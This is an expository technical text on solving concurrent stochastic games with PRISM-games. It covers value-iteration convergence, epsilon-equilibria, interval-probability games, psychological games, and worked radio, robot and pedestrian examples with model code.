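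The same obstacle limits the usefulness of the easier check. With a single player, a subgame-perfect profile is a strategy that is optimal after every history. If every game with a short description had such a strategy that a small transducer could implement, one could find it by trying all small transducers, and Balaji and colleagues' problem would be in PSPACE. Assuming that PSPACE is smaller than EXPTIME, some games therefore have no subgame-perfect profile that fits in a small transducer, and any small transducer proposed for them will fail the check.

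### When the gap disappears

Without chance, checking for a Nash equilibrium is also in PSPACE. In their 2022 paper, Rajasekaran and Vardi considered players with deterministic strategies, each of whom either achieves its goal or does not. A player who deviates then needs only one path to its goal through the product of the game and the transducers. A program can search for this path step by step without storing earlier steps. With chance, a plan has to cover every outcome of every random move, and this branching lets the game simulate universal steps.

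If the length of the horizon is polynomial in the size of the rest of the input, a program can compute the value of the best deviation by exploring the tree one branch at a time. It stores only the current branch and some partial sums, all of polynomial length, so the Nash check is also in PSPACE.

Both checks are even easier for strategies in the form that PRISM-games produces, which give a distribution for every state and time step. A strategy for a million steps fills a table with a million entries per state, and a deviating player's MDP has only one state for each pair of a game state and a time. Backward induction solves this MDP in a number of arithmetic operations polynomial in the size of the tables. The exponential complexity of the Nash check therefore arises for small machines that run for a very long time, especially if there are many of them.

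### Exact answers and small gains

Both theorems concern exact equilibria, so any gain from deviating, however small, disqualifies a profile. This is a strict standard for strategies that randomise. For example, the radio game with three slots has an equilibrium in which both users follow the strategy that is optimal against a hostile opponent. Under this strategy, each user transmits in the first slot with probability 1/3.

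However, 1/3 has no finite decimal or binary expansion, so any decimal or binary version of this profile is approximate. If an engineer rounds 1/3 to 0.333, a user who transmits in the first slot for certain succeeds with probability 0.8335, compared with about 0.8333 under the profile. An exact checker therefore rejects the rounded profile, even though the user gains less than 0.0002 by deviating.

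An ε-Nash equilibrium allows for this by requiring only that no player can gain more than ε by deviating. To test for one, Henzinger and Thejaswini compare each player's expected payoff under the profile with the highest payoff that player could get by deviating. The profile passes if the difference is at most ε for every player. With ε = 0.001, the rounded strategies pass.

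## Objectives without a step limit: approximation by deeper trees

Many properties have no step limit. An engineer may ask whether a message ever arrives, or how much energy a robot uses before it reaches its goal. Play can then go on forever, so there is no last step from which to work backward. PRISM-games instead uses value iteration, which solves the game with a limit of one step, then two, then three, until the results barely change.

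Each iteration adds one layer at the top of the game tree and reuses the values computed for the layers below. When player 1 wants to reach a target, the result after t iterations is the exact value of the game in which player 1 loses unless it reaches the target within t moves. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen (2010), in *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration*, use this fact to study how fast the method converges.

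### Repeated rock-paper-scissors

Suppose two players repeat rock-paper-scissors until someone wins a round, and player 1 maximises the probability of being that winner. Write vₙ for the value with n rounds left, with v₀ = 0. A win is worth 1, a loss 0, and a draw vₙ₋₁. As in the one-shot game, both players do best to play each action with probability 1/3, so the value is the average of these three numbers:

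vₙ = (1 + vₙ₋₁)/3

which gives 1/3, 4/9, 13/27 and in general vₙ = (1 − 3⁻ⁿ)/2. The values rise towards 1/2, the value of the game without a limit. For any reachability objective they can never fall, because extra steps only give player 1 more time.

In the version by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a draw leads to a separate state, and the players need an extra step to restart. As the step limit increases from 1, the values of the starting state are therefore 1/3, 1/3, 4/9, 4/9 and so on. A solver that checked only this state would stop after two iterations and return 1/3. PRISM-games does not stop there, because it checks the largest relative change over all states, and the draw state's value changes whenever the starting state's value does not.

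### Why a small change can hide a large error

In rock-paper-scissors, each change is a third of the one before, so the remaining error is half the last change. The radio game converges much more slowly. With k slots left, user 1's value against a hostile user 2 is 1 − (1 − q)/k, which tends to 1 as k grows. For q = 1/2, the change first drops below one millionth at the 708th iteration. The error is then still about 0.0007, some 700 times the tolerance, because the many small remaining changes add up.

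Under the strategy from that iteration, user 1 transmits with probability 1/708 in every slot, which guarantees success with probability 0.9993. No strategy guarantees success with probability 1, because user 2 can transmit in the first slot where user 1 might transmit. User 1 can get arbitrarily close to 1 by transmitting with a lower probability in each slot, but it then waits longer on average.

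PRISM-games can use graph algorithms to find states with value 0 or 1 before it starts iterating, which would solve this example. But if outside interference also destroys one in ten of user 1's messages, all the values are multiplied by 0.9. Convergence is just as slow, and the graph algorithms can no longer determine the starting state's value.

Hansen and colleagues constructed much worse cases. In their game, Lucifer secretly picks a number from 1 to m, and Dante tries to guess it. Dante loses if his guess is too high and starts again if it is too low. He wins after N correct guesses in a row. The value is 1 for all N and m, but a good strategy must take extremely small risks. For N = 7 and m = 2, writing down a strategy that wins with probability above 0.9 takes about 64 decimal digits of precision.

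For this seven-guess game, Hansen and colleagues ran strategy iteration, a related algorithm whose results are never below those of value iteration. After 100 million iterations, it had reached only 0.248. Over the last 90 million, the result rose by less than 3 · 10⁻¹⁰ per iteration on average, so a rule that stops when changes become small would have ended the run much earlier.

They also proved lower bounds for value iteration:

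- With a single guess, an error below ε requires at least (1/ε)ᵐ⁻¹/(e·m) iterations, where e ≈ 2.718. For ten numbers and ε = 0.1, that is more than 36 million. The number of iterations can therefore be exponential in the number of actions even if only one state is undecided.
- With N guesses, the number of iterations can be doubly exponential in N. For two numbers and 20 guesses, any run of fewer than 2¹⁰²⁴ iterations gives a result below 0.003.

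These are worst cases. Grobelna and colleagues point out that value iteration usually beats linear or quadratic programming in practice on MDPs and turn-based games. For concurrent games, an exact method can decide in polynomial space whether the value is at least p, but it is too slow to be practical.

### Bounding the value from above

A solver can control the error by computing an upper bound as well. In rock-paper-scissors, if we count an undecided game as a win for player 1, the upper bound starts at 1 and falls to 2/3, 5/9 and then 14/27. After n rounds the two bounds are 3⁻ⁿ apart, so 13 rounds are enough for an error below one in a million.

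In the radio game with outside interference, the upper bound stays at 1, although the true value is 0.9. User 1 can always wait, and the solver assigns waiting the current upper bound of 1, even though a user who waits forever never delivers anything.

Grobelna and colleagues solve this problem by looking for sets of states where play can stay forever and staying looks better to the maximiser than leaving. They lower the upper bound there to the best value the maximiser can get by leaving. In s₂, where user 2 has no energy left, leaving means transmitting, which is worth 0.9. They prove that the two bounds always meet, which makes theirs the first sound stopping rule for these games. A rule published in 2009 could set the upper bound below the true value, and one from 2019 did not always terminate. Grobelna and colleagues left an efficient implementation to future work.

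With expected rewards, iteration can also settle on a value that is too low. Suppose play is in s₂ and user 1 minimises the energy it spends until its message arrives. Waiting uses no energy, so an iteration that starts at 0 stays there. The correct value is 1, because a path that never reaches the target counts as using infinite energy. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore first replace every zero reward with a small positive number, which gives an upper bound, and then iterate from that bound with the original rewards.

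### Two objectives without a deadline

For nonzero-sum objectives, value iteration solves a bimatrix game in each state, as it does when there is a step limit. Once one player's objective is settled, the algorithm solves an MDP for the other player with no step limit, so it can finish sooner than the tree would suggest. If both radio users want their messages to arrive eventually, the first iteration already gives (1, 1) in s₀, because one user transmits and the other is then certain to succeed in the MDP.

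The software tests for convergence using the sum of the two payoffs, because the individual payoffs need not be unique.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues require that each objective is eventually settled:

- If a player maximises the probability of φ₁ U φ₂, play must reach a state where φ₂ holds or φ₁ fails with probability 1.
- If a player's objective is the reward until a target, play must reach the target with probability 1.

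These conditions must hold from every state and under every strategy profile, including profiles that no sensible player would use. Graph algorithms can check them. They resemble Shapley's assumption that play ends. Zero-sum analysis needs a similar condition only when rewards are accumulated until a target is reached and some of them are negative. Without it, a state's value can switch forever between 0 and −1.

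The radio game without a deadline doesn't meet the condition, because both users can wait forever and because no message can arrive after play reaches s₄. A modeller could add a small chance in each slot that the channel closes for good, and add the label "lost₁" to the states where user 1's message can no longer arrive. The objective ¬lost₁ U sent₁ then meets the condition, and the same change works for user 2.

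### What goes wrong when players can stall

In one of the group's counterexamples, two players take turns deciding whether to stop or pass. If player 1 stops, player 1 wins with probability 1/4 and player 2 with probability 3/4. If player 2 stops, the probabilities are reversed. If both pass forever, nobody wins. Value iteration gives these payoffs, with player 1's first:

| iteration | player 1 to move | player 2 to move |
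|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 3/4 | 3/4, 1/4 |
| 2 | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/4, 3/4 | 3/4, 1/4 |
| 4 | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 3/4 |

With one step left, the player to move has to stop, because passing gives 0. With two steps left, the player to move passes, and the other player then has to stop. With three steps left, passing gains nothing, because the other player would pass the move back. The pattern then repeats.

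The sum is always 1, so a convergence test based on the sum would pass even though the payoffs never converge. The game does have equilibria. In one, player 1 always stops and player 2 always passes, and in the other the roles are reversed. In a variant with rewards, the sum itself alternates between 4/3 and 7/3.

### From deep trees to approximate equilibria

A subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium is a profile that is an ε-Nash equilibrium after every history. Kwiatkowska and colleagues argue that, under the stopping conditions, enough iterations produce one for any ε > 0. The core of their argument for success probabilities is as follows.

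1. Since the game is finite and every profile settles the objectives with probability 1, there are numbers m and p > 0 such that any profile settles them within m steps with probability at least p, from any state. The chance that they are still open after j · m steps is at most (1 − p)ʲ. In a deep enough tree, this chance is below ε whatever the players do.
2. Backward induction gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the tree, so no deviation gains anything within it.
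3. Let the players follow these strategies in the full game and continue in any way after the tree ends. The extra steps cannot lower anyone's success probability, and they add at most ε to the payoff of a deviation. No player can therefore gain more than ε.

This covers the start of the game and every history that leaves enough steps in the tree. To cover all histories, Kwiatkowska and colleagues keep using the choices from the last iteration forever. They argue that the computed values converge, and that these choices therefore match those of many earlier iterations.

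This last step can fail. Suppose player 1 chooses between options A and B, after which chance alone decides when play ends. Player 1 succeeds when play ends under either option, but player 2 succeeds only if it ends under A. The options differ in how soon play is likely to end:

| steps after the choice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ended under A** | 3/4 | 3/4 | 15/16 | 15/16 | 63/64 |
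| **ended under B** | 0 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 31/32 | 31/32 |

If the pattern continues, play ends with probability 1 under both options, so the stopping condition holds. But player 1 prefers A when the number of steps after the choice is odd and B when it is even, so the sum of payoffs alternates between almost 2 and almost 1 and never converges. The difference between player 1's payoffs from A and B shrinks toward 0, but it still determines whether player 2 gets almost 1 or 0.

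Now suppose player 2 moves first and either lets player 1 choose or takes a coin toss that gives player 2 success with probability 1/2. In the last iteration, player 2's choice is based on player 1's choice from the iteration before, which is the opposite of player 1's latest choice. If the latest choice is B, player 2 lets player 1 choose and gets 0 instead of 1/2. If it is A, player 2 takes the coin toss and gets 1/2 instead of 1. So however many iterations the solver runs, player 2 could gain 1/2 by deviating from a profile built from the last iteration alone. The convergence test would at least reveal the problem, since the sum keeps changing.

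Equilibria still exist in such games. As the trees get deeper, the action probabilities in some sequence of their equilibria converge after every history. Because late steps matter so little, the limit is an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium. It may not maximise social welfare, since backward induction can miss the best equilibrium even in a finite tree.

### Whether exact equilibria exist without the stopping conditions

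If one player wants to reach a target and the other wants to prevent it, an exact equilibrium may not exist. Chatterjee and colleagues note that in such games a profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when both strategies are optimal. Without a deadline, user 1 has no optimal strategy against a hostile user 2, so that game has no Nash equilibrium, but it does have ε-equilibria. In one, for q = 1/2 and ε = 0.001, user 1 transmits with probability 1/500 in every slot and user 2 transmits in the first slot.

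Less is known about games in which every player has its own target to reach. A 2004 paper claimed to have found a two-player game of this kind without a Nash equilibrium, but a 2014 paper showed that the claim was flawed. In May 2026, Rajasekaran and Vardi still described the existence of equilibria, both Nash and subgame-perfect, as an open question. According to *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium* (2019), the question was open even for two players in a game without chance. That paper gives a turn-based game in which both players want to stay within a set of safe states and no equilibrium in memoryless strategies exists.

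Kwiatkowska and colleagues avoid the question by defining their formulas in terms of ε-equilibria, which they say exist for every ε > 0 and every objective in their logic. The more recent *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* assumes that a memoryless equilibrium with prescribed payoffs exists and studies how hard it is to find a profile within ε of it. The exact complexity of that problem remains open.

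### Combining a deadline with an open-ended objective

Sometimes only one player has a deadline. Suppose user 1's message has to arrive in the first slot, while user 2's may arrive at any time:

⟨⟨usr₁:usr₂⟩⟩max=?(P[F≤1 sent₁] + P[F sent₂])

Kwiatkowska and colleagues turn this into a problem with two unbounded objectives by adding a step counter to the state. For a deadline of k steps, each new state is a pair (s, n), where n rises by 1 each step until it reaches k + 1, where it stays. The labels for the bounded objective apply only while n ≤ k. Here k = 1, so reaching (s₁, 1) counts as success for user 1, but reaching (s₁, 2) does not.

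A player who has not met the deadline when the counter reaches k + 1 has failed. The bounded objective is therefore always settled by then, so only the other objective has to meet the stopping condition. For rewards accumulated over k steps, the modified game sets that player's rewards to zero once the counter reaches k.

In the example, user 1 gets nothing by waiting, so it transmits at once. User 2 then succeeds with probability 1/2 if it also transmits and with probability 1 if it waits. In the only equilibrium, user 1 transmits first and user 2 waits, so both messages arrive. User 1's deadline fixes the order of transmission, which the original game left open.

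The counter multiplies the number of states by up to k + 2. The radio game grows from 5 states to 15, 11 of which are reachable from the start. With a deadline of 1,000 steps, it would have 5,010 states.

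## Relaxing the model: uncertain probabilities and payoffs that depend on beliefs

In the radio game, both messages survive a collision with probability exactly 1/2. An engineer would have to estimate that number from measurements, and might only be confident that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The payoffs depend only on what happens to the messages, not on what anyone expected. Researchers have relaxed both assumptions, and each change affects the game tree and the computation needed to solve it.

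### Intervals instead of probabilities

He and Parker replace each transition probability with a range. In an interval CSG, the probability of moving from state s to each possible next state s′ under joint action a has a lower and an upper bound. The actual distribution over next states can be any that respects these bounds and adds up to 1. In the radio game, for example, play moves after a collision to s₃ with a probability q between 0.4 and 0.6, and to s₄ otherwise.

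To obtain results that hold across the whole range, He and Parker add an imaginary player, nature, who picks the worst distribution once the others have acted. Each joint action a now leads from s to an intermediate node (s, a), where nature picks a distribution, and chance then draws the next state. Nature needs to consider only the corners of the allowed set, because its objective is linear in the probabilities. After a collision, the corners are q = 0.4 and q = 0.6. The two-step radio tree gains 14 intermediate nodes, one for each joint action at each node, but nature has a choice at only two of them, one for a collision in each slot.

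Nature chooses separately for each state and joint action and, when there is a step limit, for each step. This can be too pessimistic if the same unknown probability applies to several random outcomes. For example, suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability p between 0.4 and 0.6, and a player wins if two tosses differ. For any fixed p, the player wins with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at least 0.48. If nature can pick p again after seeing the first toss, it can make a repeat more likely and reduce the player's probability of winning to 0.4.

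The lower bound on each possible transition's probability must be above zero, so that all games in the range have the same possible transitions. Without a step limit, the value can change abruptly when a transition's probability falls to zero. For example, a sender who can retry forever succeeds with probability 1 if each attempt works with any positive probability, and with probability 0 if no attempt can work. *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (2011) proves that the value varies continuously with the probabilities as long as the possible transitions stay the same, and that it can jump if they change.

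A step limit rules out such jumps. If the probability of any set of next states changes by at most d in each row, the value of reaching a target within k steps changes by at most k · d. Less is known about long-run average payoffs. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) lists as an open problem whether one near-optimal strategy can work for all sufficiently close transition probabilities.

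### Zero-sum games: nature joins the opponent

If user 2 is hostile, user 2 and nature both play to make user 1's message fail, so He and Parker merge them into one player. This leaves an ordinary two-player zero-sum game. Its value, called the robust value, is the most user 1 can guarantee against every strategy of user 2 and every distribution in the range.

In the radio game, nature picks q = 0.4 after any collision, so user 1's two-slot guarantee of (1 + q)/2 falls from 0.75 to 0.7. User 1's best strategy is still to toss a fair coin in the first slot. If nature instead picked q to help user 1, the value would be 0.8. The guarantee for the true q must therefore lie between 0.7 and 0.8, and He and Parker recommend computing both bounds in this way.

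They also prove that the value stays the same if nature has to commit to its distributions before the players act. The solver can therefore work out nature's choice for each joint action in advance, with a greedy method:

1. Sort the possible next states from worst to best for player 1.
2. Give each of them its lower bound.
3. Hand out the remaining probability from the worst state upward, without exceeding any upper bound, until the total is 1.

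The resulting averages fill the matrix, and the usual linear program solves it. The solver never has to build the intermediate nodes.

Nature's choice can depend on how many steps are left. In one of the paper's examples, a player reaches the target with probability 0.5, and nature can split the rest in two ways. It can assign 0.4 to staying put and 0.1 to a dead end, or 0.2 to staying put and 0.3 to the dead end. With one step left, both splits are equally bad for the player. With two steps left, a player who stays put can try again, so nature chooses the second split, which lowers the chance of reaching the target from 0.7 to 0.6.

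### Equilibria that hold across the range

For players with separate objectives, He and Parker use robust Nash equilibria, which are strategy profiles where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, whichever distributions in the range are the true ones. As before, they require this to hold after every history.

Taking turns in the radio game passes this test. If user 1 transmits in the first slot and user 2 in the second, no collision occurs, so the payoffs are (1, 1) for every q. A user who deviates in the first slot causes a collision in one of the two slots and succeeds with probability at most 0.6. If both users wait in the first slot, both transmit in the second, and each succeeds with probability at least 0.4, compared with 0 for staying silent.

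The equilibrium in which both users toss coins is less robust. It remains an equilibrium if q is unknown but the same in both slots, but it can fail if q differs between them. For example, if q is 0.4 in the first slot and 0.6 in the second, user 1 succeeds with probability 0.7 by transmitting in the first slot and 0.8 by waiting, so it does better by waiting than by tossing the coin.

Some games have no robust equilibrium, even though every game in the range has an ordinary one. This can happen even with a single player. Suppose a user chooses between two channels, each of which delivers the message with an unknown probability between 0.4 and 0.6. For any given pair of probabilities, the user should pick the better channel, or either one if they are equal, but no choice, random or not, is best for every pair. He and Parker give an example of the same form.

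The user can still guarantee 0.4 with either channel, so the game has a robust value even though it has no robust equilibrium. The example also shows that the paper's claim that robust equilibria and robust optimal strategies are equivalent in zero-sum games is too strong. The channel game becomes zero-sum if we add an opponent who has no choices and receives the negative of the user's payoff. Both channels are then robust optimal, but there is still no robust equilibrium. The computation of robust values does not depend on the claimed equivalence.

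### Nonzero-sum games: nature as a third player

When both players have their own goals, nature cannot simply join one of them. He and Parker make it a third player who minimises the other two players' social welfare. Every robust equilibrium of the original game is then part of an equilibrium of the three-player game, but the reverse can fail, as this one-shot game from the paper shows:

| | player 2 picks A | player 2 picks B |
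|---|---|---|
| **player 1 picks A** | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| **player 1 picks B** | 0.2, 0.7 | 2p, 1 − p |

Here p lies between 0.2 and 0.4. If both players pick B, the sum of their payoffs is 1 + p, so nature picks p = 0.2 and the payoffs are (0.4, 0.8). Neither player gains by switching to A, which would give player 1 only 0.2 and player 2 only 0.7. But if p is actually 0.4, player 2 gets 0.6 from B and does better by switching. Both picking B is therefore an equilibrium against nature but not a robust one. Player 2 is also not guaranteed 0.8, because p = 0.2 gives the lowest sum but player 2's highest payoff.

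The algorithm has to filter out such profiles. For each candidate equilibrium of a stage game, it fixes one player's strategy and lets the other player deviate. Nature now chooses the distributions that make the deviation as profitable as possible. This is an MDP with interval probabilities, whose value is the largest possible gain. The algorithm discards the candidate if either player can gain, and selects the remaining candidate with the largest worst-case sum.

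The algorithm stops if no candidate survives in some state, but the whole game may still have a robust equilibrium, because the algorithm keeps only one equilibrium at each later stage. For example, a player might choose between two routes, each of which leads to a stage X with an unknown probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise to an end worth 1 to each player. Suppose X has two equilibria, with payoffs (2, 2) and (1, 1). If the algorithm stores (2, 2), the player wants the route that is more likely to reach X, and neither route is best across the range. If it stored (1, 1) instead, the player would have no preference between the routes, and a robust equilibrium would exist.

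### What the intervals cost

He and Parker tested their extension of PRISM-games on existing models. In most cases, they widened every probability other than 0 and 1 into an interval extending 0.01 in each direction. Some results are below, with running times in seconds. The values in the nonzero-sum rows are sums over both sides.

| game | states | time, exact | time, intervals | value, exact | value, intervals |
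|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero-sum: robot 1 reaches its goal within 12 steps | 20,450 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| zero-sum: an investor's profit, 36-month model | 1,398,441 | 855 | 1,012 | 4.85 | 4.70 |
| nonzero-sum: two robots with limits of 12 and 14 steps | 20,450 | 8.0 | 4,326 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| nonzero-sum: one radio user and a coalition of two | 33,886 | 1,148 | 6,109 | 34.35 | 34.06 |

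In zero-sum games, using intervals roughly doubled the running time at worst. In the largest ALOHA model, with over two million states, it shortened the running time from 78 to 71 minutes because value iteration converged in fewer rounds. The slowdown was much greater in nonzero-sum games. The two-robot game took over 500 times as long, since the solver has to test every equilibrium of each stage game against both players' deviations. In another version of that game, where the robots minimise their expected costs, the search ended without finding a robust equilibrium.

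In the first row, an uncertainty of 0.01 in each probability accumulates over 12 steps and lowers robot 1's guarantee by 0.10.

In the published zero-sum results where a coalition minimises a quantity such as expected time, the values fall when intervals replace the exact probabilities. In the largest ALOHA model, for instance, the expected time that two users can ensure falls from 4.65 to 4.54. A worst-case value could not fall, because the intervals contain the exact probabilities. Nature therefore appears to choose probabilities that favour the coalition in these queries, which makes the results optimistic estimates rather than guarantees.

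### Payoffs that depend on expectations

Interval games still assign a fixed payoff to each path. But people may also care about how an outcome compares with what they expected, or about what others expected of them. Economists introduced psychological games in 1989 to model such motives, including regret, trust and fear. *Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) presents a prototype that solves these games in PRISM-games.

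A player's first-order belief concerns the strategies that the others will use. Its second-order belief concerns the others' first-order beliefs, and so on. Player i's payoff uᵢ(bᵢ, a) depends on all of its beliefs bᵢ as well as on the joint action a. A psychological Nash equilibrium is a pair (b, σ) of beliefs and strategies that meets two conditions:

- The beliefs match the strategies. Every player is certain that the others follow σ, certain that the others are certain of this, and so on.
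- For every player i and every alternative strategy σᵢ′, uᵢ(bᵢ, σ) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ, σ₋ᵢ[σᵢ′]).

The same bᵢ appears on both sides of the inequality because a player's deviation changes what happens without changing anyone's prior expectations. As *Bayesian Games with Intentions* (2016) also points out, checking such an equilibrium requires only the beliefs that match the strategies. A solver can therefore write each belief as the actual probability of an action, so the payoff table contains formulas instead of numbers.

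In one of the case studies, a vehicle approaches a pedestrian who has no right of way. The vehicle slows down with probability p_r and maintains its speed with probability p_m. The pedestrian crosses with probability p_c and waits with probability p_w. In each pair of payoffs, the vehicle's comes first:

| | pedestrian waits | pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **vehicle slows** | 1 − p_w, 1 − p_r | 1 + p_c, 1 + p_r − μ·p_c |
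| **vehicle maintains speed** | 1 + p_w, 1 + p_m | 1 − p_c, 1 − p_m − μ·p_c |

The constant μ measures the pedestrian's fear of a penalty for jaywalking. For every μ, there is an equilibrium in which the vehicle maintains its speed and the pedestrian waits, with payoffs (2, 2).

Both players can also randomise in equilibrium. On average over the pedestrian's actions, the vehicle gains 2(p_c − p_w) by slowing down instead of maintaining its speed, so it is indifferent when p_c = 1/2. The pedestrian gains 2(p_r − p_m) − μ·p_c by crossing instead of waiting, so with p_c = 1/2 it is indifferent when p_r = 1/2 + μ/8.

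For μ = 2, the vehicle therefore slows down with probability 3/4, as Kwiatkowska and colleagues report. In one encounter out of eight, the pedestrian steps out in front of a vehicle that maintains its speed. The social-welfare rule would discard this equilibrium because its payoffs are only (1, 1/2), but a safety engineer would want to know about it. When μ exceeds 4, no equilibrium with crossing remains, so the published results for μ = 5 contain only the equilibrium in which the pedestrian waits.

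### Why backward induction needs a restriction

In a game with several steps, a payoff may depend on beliefs about earlier choices. Suppose user 2 resents user 1 for taking the first slot, and the resentment is stronger the less user 2 expected it. User 2's payoffs in s₁ then depend on the probability that user 1 transmits in s₀. Backward induction has to solve s₁ before s₀, when this probability is still unknown. But the probability depends on the payoffs from s₁ onward, so neither stage can be solved first.

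Kwiatkowska and colleagues avoid the circularity by allowing only local beliefs. In each state, rewards may depend on what the players expect one another to do in that state, but not on expectations about other states. Each stage game is then a one-shot psychological game. Its payoffs are the belief-dependent rewards plus the expected values of the successor states, which the solver has already computed, so backward induction works as before.

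The restriction excludes some natural models. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a fair or a greedy split of some money and the other accepts or rejects it. The responder's anger at a greedy offer depends on an earlier decision, so the paper models both players as choosing at once, which means the responder cannot react to the actual offer. The prototype does not support dynamic psychological games, a more general theory in which players can update their beliefs during play.

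The stage games are also harder to solve. Even with two players, the solver needs a nonlinear program for each combination of supports. When only one player has a choice and is indifferent, the solver cannot assume that some single action is best for the others, as it could in an ordinary game. In one of the paper's examples, player 2 picks an action with probability p and always gets 0, while player 1 has no choice and gets 40p/9 − 400p²/81. Player 1's payoff peaks at 1 when p = 0.45, so the equilibrium with the largest total payoff requires player 2 to randomise.

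### The crossing over several rounds

Kwiatkowska and colleagues also repeat the pedestrian crossing for up to ten rounds. The state includes two counters, which start at 0 and cannot fall below it. One rises when the vehicle slows down and falls when it maintains its speed. The other rises when the pedestrian waits and falls when the pedestrian crosses. An attention coefficient γ is the probability that a counter registers the latest action. Payoffs now depend equally on these counters and on expectations for the current round, so the players can respond to past behaviour even though their beliefs remain local.

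With μ = 1, the pedestrian crossed less often and earned more as γ increased, while the vehicle slowed down less often. These results are averages over ten runs. Each run picked an equilibrium at random in every state, because listing all equilibria of the whole game was impractical. The results describe equilibria of a model with invented payoffs, so they are weak evidence about how real pedestrians behave.

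For γ strictly between 0 and 1, the five-round game had 91 states and took 6 seconds to solve. The ten-round game had 506 states and 5,446 transitions and took 58.7 seconds. The two-robot game with exact probabilities, which has 40 times as many states, took only 8 seconds on a different computer.

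## PRISM-games: modelling language, case studies and measured limits

Most of the algorithms described so far run in PRISM-games, which is free, open-source software for all major operating systems. According to PRISM's news page, the first version appeared in February 2012, version 3.0 added concurrent games in May 2020, and version 3.2 added correlated and fair equilibria in November 2023. The most recent release listed there, 3.2.2 of January 2026, adds support for a new file format.

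### The radio game as a program

A PRISM-games model consists of modules, each with its own variables and commands. A command has the form `[action] guard -> update`. A player may choose the action when the guard is true, and the update then changes the module's variables, possibly at random. This is the radio game with one message and one transmission per user:

```
csg
player usr1 mac1 endplayer
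player usr2 mac2 endplayer

const double q = 0.5;

module channel
  c : bool init false;      // messages lost in a collision?
  [t1,w2] true -> (c'=false);
  [w1,t2] true -> (c'=false);
  [t1,t2] true -> q : (c'=false) + (1-q) : (c'=true);
endmodule

module mac1
  sent1 : bool init false;  // has the message arrived?
  e1 : bool init true;      // any energy left?
  [w1] true -> true;
  [t1] e1 -> (sent1'=!c') & (e1'=false);
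endmodule

module mac2 = mac1 [sent1=sent2, e1=e2, w1=w2, t1=t2] endmodule

rewards "delay1"
  !sent1 : 1;
endrewards

rewards "overlaps"
  [t1,t2] true : 1;
endrewards
```

The first line declares a concurrent stochastic game, and the next two give each user control of one module. The line that defines `mac2` copies user 1's module and renames everything in it.

In ordinary PRISM models, modules move together when they share an action name. Players in a concurrent game choose different actions at the same time, so each player's actions need their own names, and a command can list several actions, such as `[t1,t2]`. The channel belongs to no player, so it must have at most one applicable command for each joint action, although that command's result can be random.

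A prime marks a variable's new value. Both users' modules read `c'`, the result of the channel's single random draw, so after a collision either both messages arrive or neither does. PRISM-games allows such references as long as they are not circular. An earlier prototype did not, so Kwiatkowska and colleagues had to add intermediate states to some models to get the same effect.

A user without energy can still choose `w1` or `w2`, which has the same effect as idling. The program has five reachable states, which match s₀ to s₄, and `c` is true only in s₄. The first reward structure counts user 1's delay, and the second counts the slots in which both users transmit.

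The zero-sum and nonzero-sum questions from the earlier sections become:

```
<<usr1>> Pmax=? [ F<=2 sent1 ]
<<usr1:usr2>>max=? ( P[ F<=2 sent1 ] + P[ F<=2 sent2 ] )
```

The answers are 0.75 and 2. A user can also leave constants undefined in the file and set them on the command line, which makes it easy to try many values of q.

PRISM-games can export the computed strategies as a graph. One example on the PRISM-games website is a radio game in which each user has two units of energy and wants to deliver two messages, with no deadline. A transmission succeeds with probability 0.9 if only one user transmits and 0.75 if both do. In the computed equilibrium, user 1 waits until user 2 has delivered both messages or lost one, and then starts to transmit. Each user reaches its goal with probability 0.9² = 0.81. A user whose first transmission overlapped with the other's could reach its goal with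 probability at most 0.75 · 0.9 = 0.675.

### Two robots on a grid

In the robot model of Kwiatkowska and colleagues, two robots start in opposite corners of a square grid, and each tries to reach the other's corner. A robot can move horizontally, vertically or diagonally towards its goal. With probability 1/4, an obstacle deflects it into a neighbouring direction, so a robot that tries to go north-west goes north or west with probability 1/8 each. The robots crash if they are in the same cell.

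With no deadline, robot 1 can guarantee a safe arrival on a 10 × 10 grid with probability 0.9392, between the values given earlier for a smaller and a larger grid. In equilibrium, both robots are sure to arrive. A warehouse operator who programs both robots can rely on the equilibrium, but only on the guarantee if the second robot belongs to someone unknown.

A deadline makes cooperation harder. The shortest route on an l × l grid takes l − 1 diagonal moves. If the robots have exactly that many steps, both take the diagonal in equilibrium, even on grids with an odd side length, where they are likely to meet in the central cell. With slightly more time on such a grid, one robot takes the diagonal and the other a longer route, because if both took the same kind of route, either could improve its chances by switching to the other kind. The robot on the diagonal has the better chance of arriving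 in time, but the equilibrium does not determine which robot that is.

He and Parker computed the sum of the two robots' success probabilities on a four-by-four grid. The sum is 1.55 if both robots have four steps, and 2.00 if robot 1 has eight steps and robot 2 has no step limit.

### Three users and a limited number of slots

The larger radio model has three users, each with energy for several transmissions and an unlimited supply of messages. User 1 plays against a coalition of users 2 and 3. A transmission succeeds with probability 0.95 if one user transmits, 0.75 if two do and 0.5 if all three do. Each side maximises the expected number of messages it delivers.

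He and Parker gave each user ten units of energy, with a limit of 20 steps for user 1 and 25 for the coalition. The equilibrium they computed delivers 26.10 messages in total. We can check this number by hand. A slot delivers 0.95 messages on average with one transmission and 2 · 0.75 = 1.5 with two, so the second transmission adds 0.55. A third adds nothing, since 3 · 0.5 is also 1.5. The best joint plan therefore puts one transmission in every slot and uses the remaining energy for second transmissions. With 30 transmissions and 25 slots, this would give

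25 · 0.95 + 5 · 0.55 = 26.5

The published figure is instead the optimum for 24 slots:

24 · 0.95 + 6 · 0.55 = 26.1

The slot is missing because the model never counts a message delivered in the last slot. The published code adds the reward for a delivery in the state that follows it, and the total over k steps leaves out the final state. With 15 units of energy per user, the same calculation gives 24 · 0.95 + 21 · 0.55 = 34.35, which again matches the published value.

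The calculation also shows that no joint plan could deliver more under this way of counting, so backward induction finds a best equilibrium here, although it can miss the best one in general.

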